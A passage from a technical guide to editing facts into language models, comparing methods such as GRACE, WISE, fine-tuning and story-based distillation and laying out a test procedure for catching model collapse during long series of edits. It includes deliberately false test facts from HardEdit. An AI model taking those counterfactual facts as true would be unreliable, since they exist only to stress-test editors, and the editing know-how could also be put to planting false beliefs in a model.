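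Settings for the same method also differ between papers, with Fang and colleagues giving an eigenvalue cutoff of 0.01 for AlphaEdit and Liu and colleagues using 0.02. Developers have more reason to tune their own method than competing ones, and AlphaEdit, REVIVE and BetaEdit each did best overall in the paper that introduced it. The most useful published result is therefore one with the same model family and batch size as the planned edits, even if another paper reports a longer series of edits.

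### Memories and adapters that leave the weights alone

GRACE attaches a lookup table to one layer. Each entry has a replacement output, a radius, and a key, which is a vector the layer received for an edited prompt. If a new input to the layer falls within the radius around a key, the layer returns that entry's output. Otherwise the model runs exactly as before.

GRACE's design makes collapse on unrelated text nearly impossible, which is the strongest argument for using it. Edits are also easy to undo, because deleting an entry removes its edit without affecting others. Storage is modest. If the key and output each have 4,096 values at 16-bit precision, an edit takes about 16 KB, and 10,000 edits take about 160 MB. The model must also compare its input with the stored keys as it runs.

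GRACE's edits often fail when a question is reworded, because the new vector falls outside the radius. But a larger radius would catch unrelated questions. In the realistic tests by Yang and colleagues, only about 2% of GRACE's edits succeeded, so its perfect locality in those tests means little.

WISE keeps a second copy of one feed-forward matrix and writes the edits into that copy. For Llama-3-8B, the extra matrix has about 59 million weights, less than 1% of the model. A router chooses between the copy and the original based on the layer's activations. To reduce interference between edits, WISE divides a long series among separate parts of the copy and later merges those parts. Because the edits share trained weights, they can generalise more than entries in a table, but removing one is harder than deleting a table entry. If the router wrongly chooses the copy, unrelated text passes through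 the edited weights.

A system can also store new facts as text and put the relevant ones into the prompt. This leaves the weights unchanged and makes edits easy to undo, but it lengthens each prompt. It also relies on the system finding the right fact and on the model using the supplied text over what is stored in its weights. Combining this method with extensive weight editing is risky, because edited models in Anand's experiments became worse at judging conflicting documents.

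### Fine-tuning over the whole set of edits

Early tests of fine-tuning usually trained the model on one edit until it succeeded, then moved on to the next. Nothing in this procedure preserves the earlier answers, so later edits overwrite them. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) instead makes repeated passes through the whole set of edits, as in ordinary training. Each fact comes up again before the model has drifted far from it, and training fits the weights to all the facts together.

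Fine-tuning is attractive because it depends little on the model's architecture and trains on complete answers. In realistic tests by Yang and colleagues, it was the only method that remained of much use even when edits were made one by one.

Training on all the facts together gives much higher edit success but can harm locality. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on paraphrased questions about the new facts. The model answered all the direct test questions correctly, including reworded ones. Its locality score fell from 97.0% to 88.4% after training on realistic updates, and from 96.5% to 52.7% after training on deliberately false facts.

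Repeated passes also require all the edits to be available at the start. If new facts arrive every day, the developer has to retrain on the old ones as well or risk losing them. Repeated passes therefore suit a monthly update better than a correction that must take effect within minutes.

### Training on stories about the new fact

Most editing methods teach a model a fact as a single sentence, and the model may then fail to use that fact when it reasons at length. Gao and colleagues found that AlphaEdit succeeded on 96.5% of realistic edits to Qwen3-32B when the model answered at once, but on only 17.5% when it reasoned step by step first. This is a serious weakness for reasoning models, and the usual edit success score would not detect it.

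Their alternative has four steps:

1. Another language model, Gemini 3, writes a short background story that explains the new fact and its connections to known ones.
2. The model to be edited writes questions that need the new fact as an intermediate step, such as asking for the slogan of the company that a newly appointed person leads.
3. The same model answers these questions with the story in its prompt, acting as a teacher.
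4. A copy with a LoRA adapter learns to match the teacher's output probabilities, usually without seeing the story.

On realistic updates with step-by-step reasoning, the trained Qwen3-32B correctly answered 94.4% of questions that depended on an edited fact, compared with 3.6% after AlphaEdit. Its locality score was 95.4%, close to the original model's 97.0%. It correctly answered 99.0% of questions that combined two or three new facts. The method also worked on Llama-3.1-70B, and Gao and colleagues report no loss on MMLU.

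Much of the gain on realistic updates comes from learning from a teacher rather than from the multi-step questions. A version trained only on direct questions scored 92.0%, compared with 94.4% for the full method. The multi-step questions mattered more for combinations of new facts, where the simpler version scored 84.4%, and for deliberately false facts. False facts also required training on the teacher's full reasoning. Without it, the model sometimes produced the edited answer in its reasoning, labelled it fictional and reverted to its old answer.

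For each fact, the developer must produce a story, several questions and the teacher's answers, and then train an adapter on a large model. This takes far more computation than solving one matrix equation, although the method still beat the others with half the usual number of questions. Removing the adapter restores the original model but also removes all the facts the adapter added. Gao and colleagues also saw the model occasionally apply a new fact where it didn't belong. Scores on earlier batches declined slowly in their sequential test, which had only five batches, so the method has not yet been tested over a long series.

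### Matching the method to the job

With any method that changes weights, edits are easiest to roll back if the developer keeps the original matrices and a list of the edits. In Llama-3-8B, the five matrices that these methods usually change occupy about 0.6 GB at 16-bit precision. Subtracting the update for one old edit does not cleanly undo it, because the method computed all later updates with that edit in place. Restoring the saved matrices and reapplying the edits that should remain is safer.

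The choices below assume that the developer tests the model's general ability during the series of edits. The edit counts come mainly from experiments on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models or those with other architectures may behave differently.

| Number of edits | Need for rollback | Computing budget | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few | Restore the saved weights | One GPU, seconds per edit | r-ROME, or MEMIT in one batch |
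| Tens to hundreds, for use in reasoning | Remove all the edits together | Enough to train an adapter on the model | Training on stories, with a detachable adapter |
| Up to about 2,000, in batches | Restore the saved weights | One GPU, a few hours | AlphaEdit on a model family where others have confirmed it, or MEMIT with earlier keys |
| Up to about 5,000, one at a time | Restore the saved weights | One GPU, plus memory for the keys | MEMIT with earlier keys |
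| 5,000 to 10,000, in batches | Restore the saved weights | One large GPU, about a day | ENCORE, or MEMIT or AlphaEdit with REVIVE |
| 5,000 to 10,000, one at a time | Restore the saved weights | As above, plus recomputing the projection | BetaEdit |
| More than 10,000, known in advance | Return to an earlier version of the model | Enough for a proper training run | Fine-tuning in repeated passes, with some ordinary text mixed in |
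| Any number, changing often | Remove single edits at once | Little for editing, more for each query | Facts stored as text and added to the prompt, or GRACE if the questions hardly vary |

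## A test procedure that catches collapse

The standard editing scores can miss a collapse completely, and perplexity doesn't catch every case either. Testing general ability after every edit would catch nearly all collapses but takes too long. A workable procedure is to check a metric that is quick to compute after every edit, test general ability at intervals, and save the weights often enough to undo the damage.

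### Settings and baselines

The tester should first record every setting that could change the result, including one that is easy to overlook: whether the tokenizer puts a start marker before the text. Llama-3-8B withstands ROME edits to one-token subjects only with this marker. The tester should tokenize one prompt in both the editing code and the deployed system and check that the first token is the same.

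The version of the editing code matters too. The developers of EasyEdit fixed bugs in its ROME and MEMIT code in November 2024 and had to update their published results. In July 2026 they overhauled the library to work with a new version of Transformers, the package that runs the models. They warn that results vary slightly with the Transformers version and the type of GPU, and that reproducing their ROME results on one benchmark requires turning off 16-bit arithmetic. Anand therefore named the exact version of EasyEdit used and kept its published hyperparameters. The record should also include the random seed, because ROME draws random prefixes.

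The next step is to run every planned test on the unedited model, using the same code that will test the edited one. Published scores are a poor substitute because small differences in prompts and scoring can shift them by several points. Saving the model's answer to each question, as well as the total score, makes it possible to count how many answers later change from right to wrong, which is more precise than comparing two totals.

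### Which facts to edit

Three sets of facts are useful. Random CounterFact facts allow comparison with published results. Facts from the intended use show what will happen in practice, so they should match the real updates in wording, language and share of repeated subjects. Difficult facts test the worst case.

Each set needs its own series, because a mixed series makes it difficult to tell whether the hard facts or the number of edits caused the damage. No test question should share a subject with an edit, because a changed answer could then be the intended effect of the edit.

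#### HardEdit

HardEdit is the main ready-made set of hard facts. Yang and colleagues built it by having GPT-3.5 imitate HardCF, their collection of disabling edits from CounterFact. In each request, they gave GPT-3.5 30 facts from HardCF and asked for ten new ones. It did not always use common one-word subjects, so they also included ten subjects from a list of about 400 in each request and repeated the main rules at the end.

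After removing duplicates they had 1,392 candidates. They used ROME to make each edit on a fresh copy of GPT-2-XL and kept the 469 facts that raised perplexity above 1,000 on the 50-sentence set. Three of them are:

| Prompt | New answer | GPT-2-XL's perplexity after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| France is famous for the | Pyramids | 10,935 |
| Tesla's founder is | Gates | 7,587 |
| Minecraft is a popular | sport | 3,837 |

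They then applied the 469 facts in sequence to GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, using ROME, MEMIT, MEND and constrained fine-tuning. The model collapsed in eleven of the twelve combinations. The exception was MEMIT on GPT-2-XL, but nearly all of its edits failed.

These results show that long series of such edits are dangerous, but they don't show how much of the danger comes from the facts themselves. Yang and colleagues did not run 469 ordinary edits for comparison, and fine-tuning and MEND had already broken Llama-2-7B with 107 ordinary facts. Repeated subjects may also have added to the damage. With 1,392 candidates and about 400 suggested subjects, each subject would appear three or four times on average, unless GPT-3.5 often used subjects that weren't on the list.

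Yang and colleagues selected only facts on which ROME breaks GPT-2-XL, which limits what HardEdit can show about other models and methods. The set can't be used to estimate how often ROME fails, and it puts ROME at a disadvantage in any comparison, because nobody selected facts that break the other methods. Llama-3-8B's start marker protects it from single ROME edits of this kind, so passing HardEdit one edit at a time would be little evidence that other facts can't break it. The set would also have missed Llama-2-7B's weakness to subjects that end in a full stop.

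A better way to test another model is to repeat the selection on it. Yang and colleagues published their full prompt, so a tester can generate new candidates and add other kinds of subject, such as names with punctuation or words in other languages. The tester then uses the method under test to make each edit on a fresh copy of the model, and keeps the facts that raise perplexity most. The original scan for single-edit collapses took about ten seconds per edit, so 1,392 candidates would take about four hours. If no candidate harms the model, the method probably has no weakness to single edits of the kinds tried, and the long series becomes the more important test.

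### Length, order and controls

The test should apply at least as many edits as are planned for deployment, in batches of the same size. A shorter test can miss a collapse, because models edited with MEMIT or AlphaEdit can seem to work well for thousands of edits and then fail quickly. Continuing the test for 50% more edits would show how close the planned number is to the point of failure.

The tester should then repeat the series with the same edits in a different order, because order can matter a great deal, as it did in Anand's AlphaEdit runs. Anand points out that a second run in the same order returns the same result, since MEMIT and AlphaEdit compute their updates by solving equations. The results then look reproducible only because nothing has varied.

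Three orders are a reasonable minimum, but they can miss a collapse. If a third of all possible orders broke the model, three random orders would all pass about 30% of the time, since $(2/3)^3 \approx 0.30$. Ten would all pass less than 2% of the time.

Changing the order of the edits also helps find the cause of a collapse. If the model breaks at the same edit wherever it comes in the series, that edit is probably a disabling edit. If the model breaks after roughly the same number of edits whatever the order, accumulated damage is more likely.

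Two control runs make the results easier to interpret. The first runs the whole procedure without changing any of the model's weights. The scores should match the baseline exactly, as they did in Anand's study. If they don't, the test code is causing some of the apparent damage.

The second control adds random noise to the edited layers, matching the norm of the real updates in each layer. If the noise does as much harm as the edits, the size of the change is enough to explain the damage. If it does much less, the editor is probably changing the weights in a particularly harmful direction. Anand found that this control is useless once an editor's updates have grown out of control. This happened to Mistral-7B with an aggressive LoRA setting, and noise of the same size destroyed the model too. In that case it makes more sense to match the noise to a checkpoint from before the model broke.

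### A plan for 1,000 edits

Suppose a developer wants to make 1,000 single edits to Llama-3-8B with a method related to MEMIT. Before starting, the developer makes 100 ordinary edits, each on a fresh copy, and records the median norm of their updates. The series then uses these measurements:

| When | What to measure | What triggers an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Before adding each update to the weights | Norm of the update matrix | More than 10 times the median for ordinary edits |
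| After each edit | Perplexity on the 50-sentence set | More than 25% above its value at the last general-ability test the model passed |
| Every 100 edits, and after any perplexity alarm | 1,000 MMLU questions, 1,000 LAMBADA passages and ten samples of generated text | More than 5 points below the unedited model on either test, or degenerate text |

The thresholds are judgements, and the developer should adjust them if ordinary edits trigger too many alarms. A limit of ten times the median norm allows for normal variation and still catches ROME's disabling edits, whose updates are hundreds of times larger than ordinary ones. The check runs before the update is applied to the weights, so the developer can hold back a suspicious edit without having to repair the model. With ROME, recording the denominator of the update is also useful.

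A perplexity alarm only triggers a test of general ability, because perplexity alone can't prove collapse. Anand's Qwen results roughly show how the 25% rule would work, although they may depend on the text used to measure perplexity. Proper MEMIT edits raised perplexity by 17%, so they would not have triggered an alarm, while all the runs that ended near chance on MMLU would have. The mild LoRA, which kept its MMLU score, would have caused at most four extra tests if perplexity rose steadily.

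The general-ability test always compares the edited model with the unedited one. If each test used the previous checkpoint as its reference, the model could lose four points every time without triggering an alarm. With 1,000 questions and a score near 60%, each result has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The difference between two independent results has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a five-point fall is unlikely to be chance. Using the same questions every time usually makes the comparison more precise.

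The plan uses LAMBADA as well as MMLU because a broken model can guess the right letter on a multiple-choice MMLU question but can almost never guess the exact word needed for LAMBADA. The generated samples can reveal a model that starts an answer well and then repeats itself. A model used for coding or translation also needs to be tested on that skill.

#### Saved copies

The developer saves the edited matrices each time the model passes a general-ability test. Each copy takes about 0.6 GB, so the original and ten later copies need less than 7 GB. AlphaEdit, and MEMIT with earlier keys, also keep a history of past edits, which the developer must save at the same points. If the developer restored the weights without the matching history, the editor would protect edits that the model no longer contains.

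Saving each update separately also helps, because the developer can rebuild the model as it was after any edit by adding the updates up to that point to the original weights, without running the editor again. For a single edit with these methods, the update to each matrix is the product of two vectors, which together contain 18,432 numbers for Llama-3-8B. At 32-bit precision, 1,000 edits to five matrices need only about 0.4 GB.

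#### Computing cost

Testing takes much less time than editing. The 50 sentences contain about 1,500 tokens, so measuring perplexity on them 1,000 times takes about 1.5 million tokens. If an MMLU question averages 150 tokens and a LAMBADA passage 100, one general-ability test takes 250,000 tokens. Running that test 18 times (once for a baseline, ten times on schedule and seven times to search for a harmful edit) adds 4.5 million, for a total of 6 million.

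A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token. On a GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second, the whole plan would take about 16 minutes. Running all 14,000 MMLU questions after every edit would take about 2.1 billion tokens, or nearly four days. Both would take longer in practice, because GPUs process short texts inefficiently and the model has to write its samples one token at a time.

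Making the edits in one order would take two or three hours at eight to ten seconds each, so three orders would take most of a working day on one GPU. The two control runs add little time because neither uses the editor.

#### What to report

A test report should include the worst result across all edit orders and checkpoints, as well as the average. If two orders leave MMLU at 60% and a third leaves it at 25%, the average is 48%, which is not close to any of the three scores. For perplexity, the median and maximum are more informative than the mean, because a single broken model can dominate the mean.

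The results should also include the full curve of scores, with the edit number on the horizontal axis and one line for each edit order. A final score doesn't show whether the model failed suddenly at edit 640 or declined from the start, and these problems need different responses. The curve also shows whether the planned number of edits is on a flat stretch or just before a drop.

### Finding the edit responsible

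Suppose the model passes the test after 600 edits and fails after 700. If perplexity jumped at edit 643, the developer can test the model as it was after edit 642 and again after edit 643, and those two tests may be enough to find the edit that made it fail. If neither perplexity nor the update norm jumped, a binary search is the quickest way to find the edit.

The developer rebuilds the model as it was after 650 edits and runs the general-ability test. If the model fails, the first failure came between edits 601 and 650. If it passes, the failure came later. Each test halves the number of possible edits, so finding the first failure among 100 edits takes at most seven tests ($2^7 = 128$). Fine-tuning updates are too large to save individually, so with that method the developer can instead rerun the series from the copy saved at edit 600, using the same random seed.

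The search relies on the model working before one particular edit and staying broken afterwards. If the damage is gradual, with the score slipping by a tenth of a point with each edit, the search will still return the edit that took the score past the limit, even though that edit did no more damage than the others. If the score moves up and down around the limit, the result depends on which points the developer tests.

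To check whether the collapse was sudden, the developer can repeat the search with a different limit, such as a loss of 15 points instead of five. Both searches will find the same edit if the collapse was sudden, but usually different ones if the decline was gradual. The search can't separate the edits within a single batch, because the editor computes one joint update for all of them. The developer can split the batch and compute the parts separately, but those updates will differ from the one that broke the model.

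### After an alarm

The developer should stop editing, save the broken weights for diagnosis and restore the last copy that passed the general-ability test. Rerunning that test on the restored model should reproduce the recorded score. If it doesn't, the restoration missed something, such as a matrix or the adapter.

The next step is to make the suspect edit alone on a fresh copy of the original model. If that copy collapses, the edit is a disabling edit. If it works normally, the developer should go back to the last good copy and repeat the series from there without the suspect, computing every later update again. The possible results call for different responses:

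| Suspect edit alone | Series without the suspect | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model collapses | Model works | A disabling edit | Rephrase the edit, skip it or use another method for it |
| Model works | Model works | The edit clashes with earlier ones | Look for earlier edits to the same subject and combine or rephrase them |
| Model works | Model still fails, perhaps a little later | Accumulated damage | Make fewer edits or change the method for the whole series |

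If the suspect edit breaks a fresh copy of the model and the series still fails without that edit, the series probably contains another disabling edit, and the developer has to search again.

Rephrasing the prompt makes most sense with the original ROME code and a one-token subject. "The company that makes Xbox is" puts other words before the subject, so the two keys the code uses for the subject should be more alike than with "Xbox is a product of". After the edit, the developer has to check that the model also gives the new answer to the original wording. If the fact isn't important, skipping the edit is safer.

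If the damage has accumulated over many edits, skipping one edit only delays the failure. The developer can restore the original weights and make all the edits in one batch, or choose a method designed for longer series of edits. Either way, the test has to start again from the first edit, because the new method may fail at a different point.

Looking for one damaged layer is less likely to help. Anand saved the updates from 1,000 MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5-7B and put them back one layer at a time. The updates to all five layers together cut the spread of the model's preferences between its memory and a false document by 38%, but no single layer's update changed it by more than 3%. Removing any one layer's update undid only about half of the effect. These results suggest that the damage comes from the combined updates, though they measure how the model handles documents, and collapse might behave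 differently.

### What EasyEdit measures by default

EasyEdit reports edit success, generalisation, locality and portability (whether the model can use the new fact in further reasoning). It skips locality if the user supplies no prompts for it. None of these measures tests general ability. EasyEdit offers PIQA questions as a separate download, but the basic example doesn't report a score for them.

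EasyEdit's default scores have the weaknesses of teacher forcing. According to *Evaluate*, a documentation page by EasyEdit's developers, zjunlp, the code takes the most likely token at each position and counts how many match the correct answer. For locality, it counts how many tokens stay the same after the edit. In March 2025 the developers added the more realistic evaluation from *The Mirage of Model Editing*, but users have to run it with a separate script.

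EasyEdit's `sequential_edit` setting controls whether edits accumulate. When it is off, EasyEdit restores the original weights after each edit, which suits a search for disabling edits. When it is on, EasyEdit computes the scores only after applying the whole series, so it doesn't show how they change along the way. A developer who follows the plan for 1,000 edits therefore has to write a loop that makes one edit at a time, runs the other tests in between, and carries over any history the editing method keeps.

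EasyEdit's rollback command works only for GRACE. Its developers said in March 2024 that other methods would follow, but the instructions still listed only GRACE in September 2026. By default, the command identifies an edit by its new answer, so two edits with the same answer could be confused unless the user gives them separate names. For other methods, the editing function can return the original values of the weights it changed, which the user can save.

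The repair for ROME is also optional. In 2024 Akshat, one of r-ROME's developers, asked EasyEdit's maintainers to adopt the corrected code (*Incorporating Corrected Implementation of ROME in EasyEdit*). They added it as a separate method and kept the original. The November 2024 bug fixes do not seem to have repaired the original, since *KnowledgeDebugger* still reproduced the collapse with it.

A user can check an installed copy of the editing code in a few minutes by editing GPT-2-XL to place China in Antarctica. Perplexity on the 50 sentences should jump with the original code and hardly change with r-ROME. The run with the original code also tests the norm and perplexity checks, since it should trigger both.
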